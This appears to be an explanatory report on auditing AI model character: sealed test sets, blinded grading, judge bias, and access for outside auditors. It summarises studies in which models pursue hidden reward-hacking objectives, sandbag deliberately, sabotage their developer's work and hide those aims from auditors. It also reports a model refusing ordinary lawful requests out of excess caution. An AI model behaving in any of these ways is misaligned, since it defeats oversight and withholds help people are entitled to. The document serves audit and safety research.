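The team has cut the apparent violation rate almost in half by choosing among ten equally good models. The effect grows with the number of candidates, but most of it comes from the first few.

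| Candidates compared | Average gain from luck, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 3.4 |

These figures are rough and describe the worst case, in which all the candidates have the same true rate. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner's lead is partly real, and luck adds only about 1.6 points. Luck also matters less if the candidates tend to fail the same scenarios, because their errors then rise and fall together. With 800 scenarios instead of 200, the gain from choosing the best of ten equal candidates falls to about 1.2 points.

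The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on scenarios that were not used to choose it. On average, its score will then return to 5%, and that is the score to publish.

Repeated use of an audit can also shape training, as when a team keeps only the changes that raise its audit score. Anthropic's standard process for fixing a behavioural problem includes trying solutions until one works well on a held-out test. This is much better than training on the test, and a drop from 22% to 3% is far too large to be luck. But the researchers tried many versions of their data, and small differences between the versions mean little. For example, when they left out the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate rose to 2%, a change they say was within the margin of error.

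A developer therefore needs at least two sets of scenarios. Trainers can use a working set as often as they like. The audit team keeps a sealed set for release decisions and tests only a limited number of candidate models on it.

### Rules for the sealed set

Before the audit begins, the audit lead should freeze the sealed set and record its hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone edits them. The lead can give the hash to a board committee or publish it without revealing the scenarios. Outsiders who later see the files can check that the auditors ran the scenarios they had committed to. NIST lists signed hashes and storage on a physically separate system among its measures for protecting audit records, and both would also work for scenarios.

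Only a short list of people should be able to open the scenario files. The restriction also has to apply to AI agents, since trainers may use models that can read a company's internal discussions, as Mythos 5 could when it reviewed a system card. Audit transcripts need the same protection because they contain the scenarios in full. Each run also sends the scenarios through the developer's servers, so the developer must keep records of those runs out of its training data.

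An access log should record who opened which file, when and why. NIST warns that people with special access to a system may interfere with audit records if they are also being audited, and it suggests limiting who can manage the logs. It also describes a rule requiring two people to approve moving or deleting a record. At an AI developer, the engineers who run the training systems should not be able to edit the log. The log won't show what people disclose in conversation, but it gives investigators a place to start if a score suddenly improves.

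While the set is sealed, trainers should receive only summaries, an approach that Google has also described for some held-out prompt sets. They might learn, for example, that the model broke the honesty rules in 14 of 200 scenarios, without seeing a description of any of them. The categories have to be broad, because a separate result for "loan applications", based on three scenarios, would reveal what those scenarios are about. The audit team should also limit the number of summaries for each model, because every new score is another chance to pick a candidate that did well by luck.

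Someone on the audit side should then search the training data for overlap. The search needs several steps, because leaked scenarios can take different forms:

1. A search for long runs of identical words finds copies. It would find the baker who overstated last year's sales, but not a florist who hides a debt from a lender.
2. A search by meaning would probably find the florist. It uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A person then reads the closest matches.
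3. A comparison of short summaries can find scenarios that have the same structure but a different subject. Each summary states the AI's goal, the temptation and the misconduct on offer.

Anthropic's experiments show why the last step is necessary. One of its synthetic training scenarios was about an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats and could sabotage a rival system. That scenario shares few words with a test about an engineer's affair, but in both, an AI with a strong goal could use unethical means to achieve it. If the search finds training data that closely matches an audit scenario, the auditors can drop that scenario or report the score with and without it. Searching the training data won't reveal an audit scenario's influence if it came only from choosing between candidate models.

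The audit team should retire a scenario from the sealed set once a trainer has seen it, the developer has published it, or the team has used it for an agreed number of decisions. Retired scenarios can move to the working set. The developer can still compare new models with any old model it has kept by running the old model on the new scenarios.

Retired scenarios can also help measure leakage. Suppose a new model breaks its specification in 2% of 400 retired scenarios and 5% of 400 fresh ones. The gap is three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5.5. The fresh scenarios may be harder, so the auditors should run both sets on an older model trained before the retired scenarios became known. If that model does equally well on both, the new model's gap is probably due to leakage or repeated use.

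### Whether trainers can fix faults they cannot see

Trainers may object that a summary doesn't help them fix anything. If they hear only that the model was dishonest in 14 of 200 scenarios, they can't tell whether it invents facts, hides bad news or gives in to pressure from users, and each fault might need a different remedy. Anthropic's process for fixing a problem begins with a theory about its root cause, which is hard to form without examples. In the case of blackmail, the researchers needed more than a violation rate to conclude that the older safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not prepared the model to act with tools.

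Financial regulators faced the same problem, since a bank gains little from a test if its defenders never find out how the attackers got in. Their rules keep the test secret from the defenders only until the attack ends. The control team then tells the defenders, called the blue team, about the test, and the attackers, called the red team, have four weeks to deliver a full report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams review it step by step. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, in which they can explore attacks that the red team had no time to try. The European Commission then requires the firm to write a plan that gives the root cause of each weakness and a proposed remedy.

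An AI developer can do the same by giving trainers the full transcripts after the audit and retiring the scenarios those transcripts reveal. If the model failed 14 scenarios, the auditors might show the trainers only seven and keep the other seven to test the fix. A model that then passes the first seven but still fails the rest has probably learned the examples rather than the principle. With so few scenarios, this is only a rough check, and a decision to release the model would need a larger set of new ones.

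Some faults need attention before the audit ends. If a red team finds a critical weakness, the ECB lets the control team begin repairs during the test, as long as the repairs disturb the test and its secrecy as little as possible. Likewise, if a character audit finds that a model gives detailed instructions for making a dangerous drug, the auditors should tell the trainers at once, even though they will no longer be able to use that scenario.

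Trainers may also need less detail than they think. To produce the advice data, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the constitution and a general description of the problem: the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. An audit team could include a similar description in a summary without revealing any scenarios. But the researchers knew the test in detail and used its scores to judge their data, so trainers who had only the description might not have done as well.

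How much detail the trainers should get also depends on the fault. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on narrow problems, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The trainers then need the exact example, and sharing it does little harm to the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider failing the blackmail test a sign of a much broader problem, and for a fault like that, detailed examples are more likely to lead to a fix that works only on the test.

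The biggest practical difficulty is time, because an AI developer may want to repair a model and release it within weeks, whereas a bank may have three years before its next test. If trainers see the failures and change the model, the old audit no longer applies, and the auditors need fresh scenarios for another round. The auditors should write enough scenarios for at least two rounds before the first one starts. Otherwise they will have to either delay the launch or test the repaired model on scenarios its trainers have already seen.

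## Blinding the human and model graders

Human and model graders can be biased even when trainers never see the scenarios. Doctors who knew which patients had received a new treatment tended to rate its results more generously, and graders who know which model is new may do the same. The obvious remedy is to hide the model's name, but blinding is harder in a character audit than in a clinic because transcripts contain many clues to which model wrote them, and the grader is often a related model.

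### The procedure, in order

Someone who neither trains nor grades the model has to prepare the transcripts. This coordinator gives each transcript a code and keeps the list that matches codes to models.

1. Remove names and dates. The coordinator replaces every model and company name with a neutral phrase such as "the assistant", including in system prompts, file paths and tool results. Dates matter because a target that gives June 2026 as the limit of its knowledge has narrowed the field to a few models. It's better to replace names than to delete whole sentences, since a sentence about the model's identity may be the evidence.
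2. Mix in other models. The batch should include older checkpoints and at least one rival developer's model, all run on the same scenarios by the same investigator. If every transcript comes from the new model, removing its name achieves nothing.
3. Randomise the order, differently for each grader. People get stricter or more tired over a long job, and if they read all the old model's transcripts first, that drift will look like a difference between models. A judge model should start each transcript with no memory of the last.
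4. Hide the hypothesis. Graders shouldn't know what the new training was meant to fix or what result their colleagues expect.
5. Have two graders score a shared sample without conferring.
6. Fix the analysis. The analyst writes down the headline measure, the grounds for excluding a transcript and the rule for settling disagreements, then runs the numbers with the models called A, B and C. Only then does the coordinator reveal the key.

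How much of a model's thinking text testers can see is an easily overlooked clue to who developed it. Some developers show the text itself, while others show a summary or nothing, and this difference is enough to tell companies apart. Graders should therefore start with only what a user would see. Some measures in Anthropic's audit require the thinking text, such as whether it would surprise someone who had read only the final answer. Graders can score those in a second pass, once the first scores are locked.

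Safeguards can also reveal which product is being graded. When one of them blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, a less capable Claude model may write the rest of the conversation. The coordinator should replace any stock notice with a neutral one and record in the key which model wrote each turn. Sessions that use copies of Anthropic's own code are harder to disguise, because the company is unlikely to send that code to a competitor's model. Graders can therefore infer that a Claude model wrote those transcripts, though the coordinator can still hide which one.

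Anthropic's judge scores every transcript on every dimension. This helps hide the hypothesis from the judge, because nothing on the scoring sheet shows that a loan application is a test of honesty. But a grader could still learn the hypothesis by reading the investigator's instructions. In Anthropic's test of adherence to its constitution, those instructions would show the grader exactly which answer Anthropic hoped for.

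The shared sample in step five shows whether the criteria are clear, but a simple percentage can overstate how well the graders agree. Suppose two people each flag 10 of the same 200 transcripts and only five of their flags coincide. They agree on 95% of the transcripts, but two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. A value that low is a reason to rewrite the criteria before anyone scores the rest. Even a high value doesn't rule out bias, as the wrinkle-filler trial showed.

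Step six matters because exclusions are easy to justify afterwards. If model B did badly in 12 strange transcripts, an analyst who knows that B is the new model may be tempted to drop them as unrealistic. An analyst who doesn't know which model is new and which is last year's has no reason to favor either one.

### What a grader has to know

A grader in a character audit needs the specification to judge a transcript, and the specification was written for one of the models in the batch. Anthropic's constitution even uses Claude's name throughout. Blinding is simpler in this respect in a drug trial, where an assessor can judge whether a wound has healed without knowing anything about the drug.

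A grader needs the criteria but does not need to know which model was trained on them. The coordinator can split the specification into criteria and replace the model's and company's names with "the assistant" and "the developer". An experienced grader will probably still recognise Anthropic's ideas, since the specification is public. This does limited harm if the batch contains transcripts from several companies' models, because the grader still will not know which company's model produced each one.

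Graders also need to know what each criterion means, or they will apply it too literally, as the judge models did when they objected to instructions for CPR. The specification's author can write guidance and sample verdicts before any transcripts exist. Graders should send later questions through the coordinator, who sends the answer to all of them. These questions should be about the rule rather than a particular transcript. Judge models can get similar guidance. In the constitution test, Anthropic scored 15 dimensions and gave the judge the relevant passage for each, with brief instructions for applying it.

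### When the style gives the model away

Regular users of chatbots often recognise a model from the phrases it repeats, its headings or the way it apologises. An auditor can find out how often graders do the same by asking them to guess which model wrote each transcript in a sample. It's best to ask after they finish grading, because graders who expect the question will start to look for clues.

Clinical researchers summarise such guesses with Bang's index, which Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. It is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counting as neither. Random guessing would give 0, and all correct guesses would give 1. Suppose graders read 100 transcripts from the new model and say whether each came from the new model or the old one. They get 62 right and 18 wrong, and answer "don't know" for 20. The index is 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44,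 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.59, so blinding largely failed.

The auditor should also calculate the index for the old model's transcripts. A grader who always answers "new" scores 1 on the new model and −1 on the old one without recognising either model. If the old model's index is also around 0.4, the graders can tell the two apart. If it is around −0.4, they tend to answer "new" whichever model wrote the transcript.

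Graders may also guess the model correctly because it behaved better, or because it followed an unusual rule that only its developer has. An audit can't hide conduct from graders, since conduct is what they are grading. To separate style from conduct, the auditor can have graders guess from a few transcripts where the specification has little bearing, such as a request for a lentil soup recipe. If they still name the right model, they are recognizing its style.

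The coordinator can then turn headings, bullet points and emoji into plain text, or have an unrelated model paraphrase every reply, and ask for guesses again. Paraphrasing is reasonable for checking whether the target told the baker from the earlier example that the sales figure was false. It would ruin a test of warmth, humour or condescension, because the wording is the evidence. For those traits, it is better to find graders who rarely use the developer's models and have no stake in the launch.

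### Changing only the label

Judge models have no financial stake in the results, but they may still be biased towards some targets. Anthropic worries that a Claude judge could be too lenient with a target that it recognises as itself or as another Claude model with the same quirks. This bias is hard to measure from ordinary scores, because a Claude judge may also rate Claude models highly when they have behaved well.

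Anthropic's test avoids the problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. The judge scores how safely an AI agent behaves in synthetic transcripts, some of which include an unacceptable act, such as the agent giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributes each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and the difference between the two scores is the bias. A small Claude model that was not one of the judges under test actually wrote every transcript, so no judge could recognise its own work.

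Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when its system prompt told it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. The bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and below 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, at 0.1 points out of 10. "Clear" here seems to mean unlikely to be due to chance, rather than large.

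That figure doesn't mean that the scores in the same system card were too high, because Mythos 5.1 was the target in that audit and the judge was its predecessor, Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account had no clear bias. The finding matters for later audits in which Mythos 5.1 is the judge. In those audits, the bias would hardly affect a comparison between two Claude models, because both would benefit. It would favor Claude in a comparison with a rival, but by less than 0.1 on average if most transcripts contain nothing to be lenient about.

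Newer judges are not reliably fairer. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. In Anthropic's own results, the bias faded after Opus 4.7 and then came back.

Removing the name should cure this bias, because the name is all that varies in the test. But Anthropic designed the test so that judges couldn't recognise their own writing, so a low score doesn't show how a judge behaves when it can. A developer could check whether its judge recognises its own writing by giving it the same guessing test as the human graders, in a separate session.

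### Judges that helped to train the target

Developers often use one model to write training data for another. *Open Character Training* does this, with a stronger model supplying the sample answers. If the model that wrote the data later serves as the judge, it is grading a model it helped train. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges in this position were clearly biased towards the student models related to them. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question. It was also hard to detect, especially on subjective questions, which is a problem for character audits because many of their questions are subjective.

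Such a judge may rate the student's answer highly without being told who wrote it, because the student has picked up the teacher's phrasing, order of points and habits of adding caveats in certain places. Blinding can't remove these traits without rewriting the answer.

Anthropic's arrangement could allow this. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, and Mythos 5 then judged its character. If Mythos 5 wrote some of that data, it judged a model it had helped train. Anthropic could settle the question by listing in a system card which models wrote the character training data and which model judged the result.

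The judge's instructions can also leak. Anthropic says each grading dimension in the constitution test was concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal, though it doesn't say it used them for training. If a developer uses the same judge and scoring prompt to reward a model in training and later to audit it, the model will learn to behave in ways that judge scores highly. The audit's scoring prompts therefore belong in the sealed set with the scenarios.

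### When judge and target have the same idea of good character

Suppose the baker asks the target to polish the loan application, and the target suggests double-checking last year's sales before sending it. The target has seen accounts showing that the sales figure is false. A strict reader would say that it should have said so directly instead of hinting. But if both the target and the judge have been trained to treat a gentle hint as the kind way to be honest, the judge will give the reply full marks whether the transcript names Claude, a rival model or no model at all.

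Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the constitution test, where a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards graded Mythos Preview and three other Claude models. It writes that a model that reasons about a situation as its grader does may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. Anthropic doesn't think the grader's biases explain much of the result, and it cites an earlier test for self-preference. If that test only changed the author's name, it is weak reassurance, because a grader that misjudges what counts as honest would make the same mistake under both names and the test would detect no bias.

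The test does offer some evidence that a Claude judge can detect faults in a Claude model. The most common failure among Mythos Preview's lowest-scoring transcripts was too much caution. Anthropic found that the model had refused to write advertising text for a lawful investment product, refused to discuss public virology papers, and treated a vague question about when a colleague was working as a sign of bad intentions. The judge, Opus 4.6, either didn't share these habits or at least marked them down. Faults that both models treat as good behavior would not appear among the low scores.

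*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) suggests that a judge's character affects its scores, though perhaps not mainly through favouritism. Models trained to have different characters scored identical stories, and the scores shifted with the judge's character. But the judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and belonging to the same family didn't help them recognise the author's character. These findings are more encouraging than those of *Preference Leakage*, but scoring a story isn't the same as judging whether someone was honest. The shift in scores should also worry auditors, because a developer that replaces its judge with a newer model may change every score in the audit even if no target has changed. The developer should rescore some old transcripts with the new judge before comparing results across years.

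### Panels of models that judge each other

EigenBench ranks models by how well they fit a given constitution. It has a group of models judge one another rather than relying on a single judge. As *Side Effects of Character Training* describes the procedure, the software picks one model at random as the judge, two others to be judged, and a scenario. The two models respond to the scenario without seeing the constitution. The judge, which doesn't see their names, assesses how well each response fits the constitution, then picks a winner or declares a tie.

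After many rounds, a statistical model turns the verdicts into a table of trust, in which each judge divides a total of 1 among the models. A model's final score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by each judge's own score (*t* = *tT*, where *t* is the list of scores and *T* is the table). Judges that do well under the constitution therefore have more influence on the final scores.

*Side Effects of Character Training* used this method on 11 versions of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, each trained on a different constitution. Training raised the intended trait by 156 Elo points on average, which corresponds to about 2.5 times as much trust, but it also had unintended effects. The version trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original model on a constitution for misalignment, more than the version trained to be misaligned, which gained 115. An audit that scored the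 sarcastic version only for sarcasm would have missed this increase. The judges saw no names, so the word "sarcasm" can't have suggested misalignment to them.

A panel still isn't protected against self-preference. Suppose two models in a panel of three each give the third, C, a trust of 0.1, while C gives itself 0.8 because it prefers its own style. C's score *c* must satisfy *c* = 0.1(1 − *c*) + 0.8*c*, which gives one third. If C had judged itself as the others did, its score would have been 0.1. On the Elo scale that EigenBench uses, that difference is 209 points. An auditor who uses this method should exclude every verdict in which a model judges itself or a close relative.

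The weighting also assumes that models with more of a trait judge it better. *Side Effects of Character Training* notes that this may fail for a constitution that describes bad behaviour, since a misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything, and suggests weighting all judges equally in such cases. The same problem could arise with a good constitution. If most of the panel regards a gentle hint as honest, those models will rate each other highly and outvote the one that doesn't.

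### Outside judges, human readers and planted faults

A judge from another developer is the cheapest way to break the link between judge and target. It has its own loyalties, however, so it works best alongside the developer's judge, with both scoring both companies' models. Suppose that developers A and B each supply a judge and a model, and the average scores come out like this:

| | A's judge | B's judge |
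|---|---|---|
| A's model | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| B's model | 7.8 | 7.9 |

A's judge scores A's model 0.6 points higher than B's model, while B's judge scores the two equally. Both judges read the same transcripts, so the quality of the models can't explain the disagreement. The table doesn't show which judge is right. A's judge may favour its own family, or A's model may really be better and B's judge may be hiding the gap by scoring B's model too high. The two judges may also share a mistake, since both companies train on much of the same public text. Using a rival's judge also means sending sealed scenarios to the rival's servers, which the contract would have to cover.

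Human readers can tell who is right if they are also blinded and read the right transcripts. Developers naturally have people check the transcripts that the judge flagged. When checking for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that scored above a low threshold. Only one showed real sandbagging. The review ruled out the other 19 as false alarms, but it could not have found any sandbagging that the judge had scored as harmless.

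A judge that shares the target's blind spots makes that kind of error, so people also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed. If they read 300 and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate among passed transcripts is below about 1%. In an audit with 4,000 passed transcripts, the judge could still have missed about 40 violations. Reading 300 long transcripts could take a few people several days, which is practical for a major release but not for every checkpoint.

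Planted transcripts allow a more direct check because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Someone who won't be grading takes transcripts that human readers have agreed are clean and edits a fault into some of them, for example by having the target accept the baker's false figure. The coordinator mixes these in with the rest. If the judge catches 80 of 100 planted faults and wrongly flags 2% of the clean transcripts, the auditor can correct the measured violation rate. A measured rate of 5% becomes (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. This judge misses a fifth of the violations but still overstates the total, because there are so many clean transcripts that its false alarms outnumber the violations it misses. The correction needs several hundred clean transcripts, because a 2% false-alarm rate measured on only 100 could really be anything from about 0.6% to 7%.

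The same method can measure whether a judge favours its own model family. The auditor plants matching faults in transcripts from the developer's model and from a rival's. If the judge catches 80 of 100 in the rival's transcripts but only 65 of 100 in its own family's, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27. Unlike changing the labels, this test would reveal leniency towards a familiar style or way of reasoning, even with every name removed.

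The most useful faults to plant are borderline ones, such as the target hinting at something it should have said plainly, because any judge will notice a target that readily helps with fraud. People have to write these faults and agree on the verdicts, preferably people who don't work for the developer and haven't asked its model for help. The edits must also match the style of the surrounding text, or the judge may flag a transcript because one paragraph reads oddly. As with audit scenarios, a planted transcript is no longer useful once trainers have seen it.

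## Giving independent auditors the access they need

Blinded graders and fresh scenarios can show how a model behaves in an audit, but not whether the developer trained it on similar scenarios or whether it behaves as well with real users. Auditors need material from inside the company to answer those questions, and outsiders usually get little of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that external evaluators often have restricted access to the model, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to do the work. The paper is about dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, but most of it applies to character audits too.

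### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Question about character |
|---|---|
| Chat | Does the model break its specification in situations the auditor invents? |
| Reasoning text | Did the model notice the problem and keep quiet? Did it suspect a test? |
| Earlier checkpoints | At which stage of training did a trait appear or disappear? |
| A version without safety training | How much of the good conduct comes from that training? |
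| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Is there internal evidence of something the model doesn't say? |
| Training data | Did the model train on the audit's scenarios or close relatives of them? |
| Specification drafts | Did the developer change the standard after seeing the model fail? |
| Internal test results | Did the developer publish the bad results along with the good ones? |
| Deployment records | Does the model behave as well with real users as it does in the audit? |
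| Staff interviews | Who saw the scenarios, and which fixes did the team try and drop? |

Reasoning text can show an auditor whether an apparent mistake was a violation. If the target polishes the baker's loan application without correcting the sales figure, it may have missed the error. If its reasoning shows that it noticed the false figure and chose to leave it, it was dishonest. Charnock and colleagues count access to reasoning text, checkpoints and versions without safety training as black-box access, because the auditor still sees only what goes into a model and what comes out.

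Specification drafts are useful to auditors because a developer can make a model compliant by lowering the standard. Suppose a draft says the model must correct false figures without being asked, and the published version says it may. If the change came a week after the model failed 14 honesty scenarios, a higher score on the next audit may reflect only the weaker rule. There could be a good reason for the new wording, so the auditors should ask the people who changed it why they did.

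Deployment records come closest to measuring inflation directly, since they show what the model did when nobody was testing it. Most real conversations put no pressure on a model to lie, so the auditors have to select ones that resemble their audit scenarios. For example, they could pull 500 real conversations in which a user wanted help with a misleading document and compare the violation rate with the rate in similar audit scenarios. Users didn't agree to have strangers read their chats, so the developer may have to remove personal details first, or let the auditors run a judge model over the records and receive only the counts.

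### Why a check for leakage needs the training data

A model's answers can't show whether it learned to be honest about money or was just trained on dialogues like the baker's. Comparing its scores on retired and fresh scenarios can suggest that some scenarios leaked into its training data, but to find the leak, someone has to compare the scenarios with that data.

The auditors don't need their own copy of the data for this. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists keyword search, semantic search (search by meaning) and clustering among the ways to trace a model's suspicious behaviour to its origins in the training data. A developer could run such a search for the auditors and return the closest passages, or only a similarity score for each scenario.

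A search service can itself cause a leak, however, because the query is the scenario. An auditor who types the baker's story into the developer's search box has just given it to the developer. There are several ways to limit the damage:

- The auditors can wait until they have locked the scores, then search and retire every scenario they used as a query.
- They can search on an isolated computer at the developer's office, with a query log that only they can read.
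- To look for exact copies, they can convert each run of 12 words in a scenario into a hash, and the developer can do the same with its training data. Any hashes that match reveal shared text, while the developer learns almost nothing about the rest. Like any search for identical text, this misses reworded scenarios.

A search of the training data that finds nothing is reassuring only if it covered all of the data. That includes ordinary documents and the practice tasks from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. To test coverage, the auditors can have someone outside the training team pick 20 items at random from the developer's training records. The auditors then search for each item. If they find only 15, the developer has to fix the index before anyone relies on it.

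### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind auditing game that is the best-known test of how much access helps auditors. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model.

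The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which developers often use in place of human raters to score another model's answers during training. This scoring can be flawed, and Marks and colleagues' model tried to exploit the flaws even when this made its answers worse for the user. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it, or recommend a film at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis.

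In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in the same three stages. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. Next, they trained it to exploit most of those flaws. It also began exploiting some that they had left out of this stage, which suggests it had learned a general objective rather than a set of specific exploits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal that objective when questioned.

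In the original game, the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The United Nations University credits much of the success to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. These tools helped the teams connect the model's odd habits to the training documents about reward models.

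This result is often given as a reason for deep access, but it is weak evidence because only one team lacked that access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without deep access. The three winners also had both weights and data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two they needed.

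The game tested only whether a team could find one strange objective that someone had planted, so it doesn't show whether independent auditors would report lower scores than a developer. Character auditors also have a much better idea of what to look for, because they start with a written specification.

AI agents have since replayed the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal workings) found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning. It had developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on others.

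### Later games give less support for opening the weights

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours would count as character faults, such as always flattering the user, agreeing with users who were wrong, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

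With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this method, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets. On models that had gone through the tougher kind of training against confessing, those tools lowered average success by three or four points compared with chat alone. Some of these tools produced false leads, which the agent then followed.

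Other recent results are also mixed. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three tools that use a model's internals all helped an auditing agent identify a planted racial bias, but one of them made the agent less successful at identifying a planted age bias. In a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents had to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

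None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, so it doesn't show whether that kind of access would have helped. It suggests that the quality of chat access is worth negotiating over. Auditors who can set the system prompt, write the start of the model's reply and send plain text will probably find more than auditors with a consumer account. Access to weights seems a lower priority for most character audits, unless auditors suspect that the model is concealing something, as when Anthropic examined Opus 4.5's internals after it had written a flattering summary of a fake scandal.

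More access can also leave auditors confidently wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a group at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second group spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one model correctly, wrongly flagging all three that were not underperforming on purpose and missing one of the two that were. The first group had given the models harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, and these looked suspicious.

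The investigators then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training revealed the sandbagger they had missed, because a single worked example restored its full performance. They still classified only two of the five correctly. The test was unusually hard because the first group was trying to fool them, but a character audit could easily go wrong in the same way. Auditors who examine only models they already suspect can't find out how often they flag models that have nothing wrong with them.

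A game from January 2026 had a more encouraging result and shows why auditors should ask for transcripts rather than averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated audit produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two saboteurs that didn't show up in the averages. These saboteurs made no effort to hide, however, and an outsider might have needed longer than the researcher, who runs such audits at Anthropic.

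### What the current proposals call for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". In a character audit, how much access is sufficient depends on the claim being tested. Chat access may be enough to test whether a model flatters people, but testing a developer's claim that it kept the audit scenarios out of training requires more.

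Charnock and colleagues are more specific. They propose three access levels, which combine a type of model access with an amount of information:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | What a character auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, sometimes with reasoning text | The specification, the system prompt, a list of safeguards | Conduct in the auditor's own scenarios |
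| 2 | Some internal activity; training on the auditor's own examples | Test methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Whether the developer's tests support its claims |
| 3 | Full internal activity; any kind of further training | Controlled searches of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | Leakage and selective reporting |

The levels suit tests of dangerous abilities better than tests of character. Auditors can search the training data only at level 3, which also gives them the deepest and riskiest access to the model. A character auditor needs that search much more than access to the model's internals, so a sensible request would be level 1 access to the model, with raw prompts and reasoning text, and level 3 information.

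Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence readers can have in the conclusions. Their lowest assurance level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A leakage search falls well short of that today, because auditors have to trust that the developer gave them all the data. Brundage and colleagues say the depth of access should be proportional to an audit's scope and assurance level, and that it might include training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

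The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, takes a narrower view in its report on third-party assessments. It says that good assessments should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. Under a strict reading, no outsider could check for leakage. But the report also describes "confirmation", in which assessors examine whether a developer's own tests were sound, and says that repeating a test may require documentation of everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. A developer that accepts this in principle could hardly refuse to show character auditors its scoring prompts. The Forum's members would have to open their own records, so they are likely to set the necessary minimum low.

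The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official rule. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The requirement concerns large-scale risks, so it probably doesn't cover tests of warmth or flattery.

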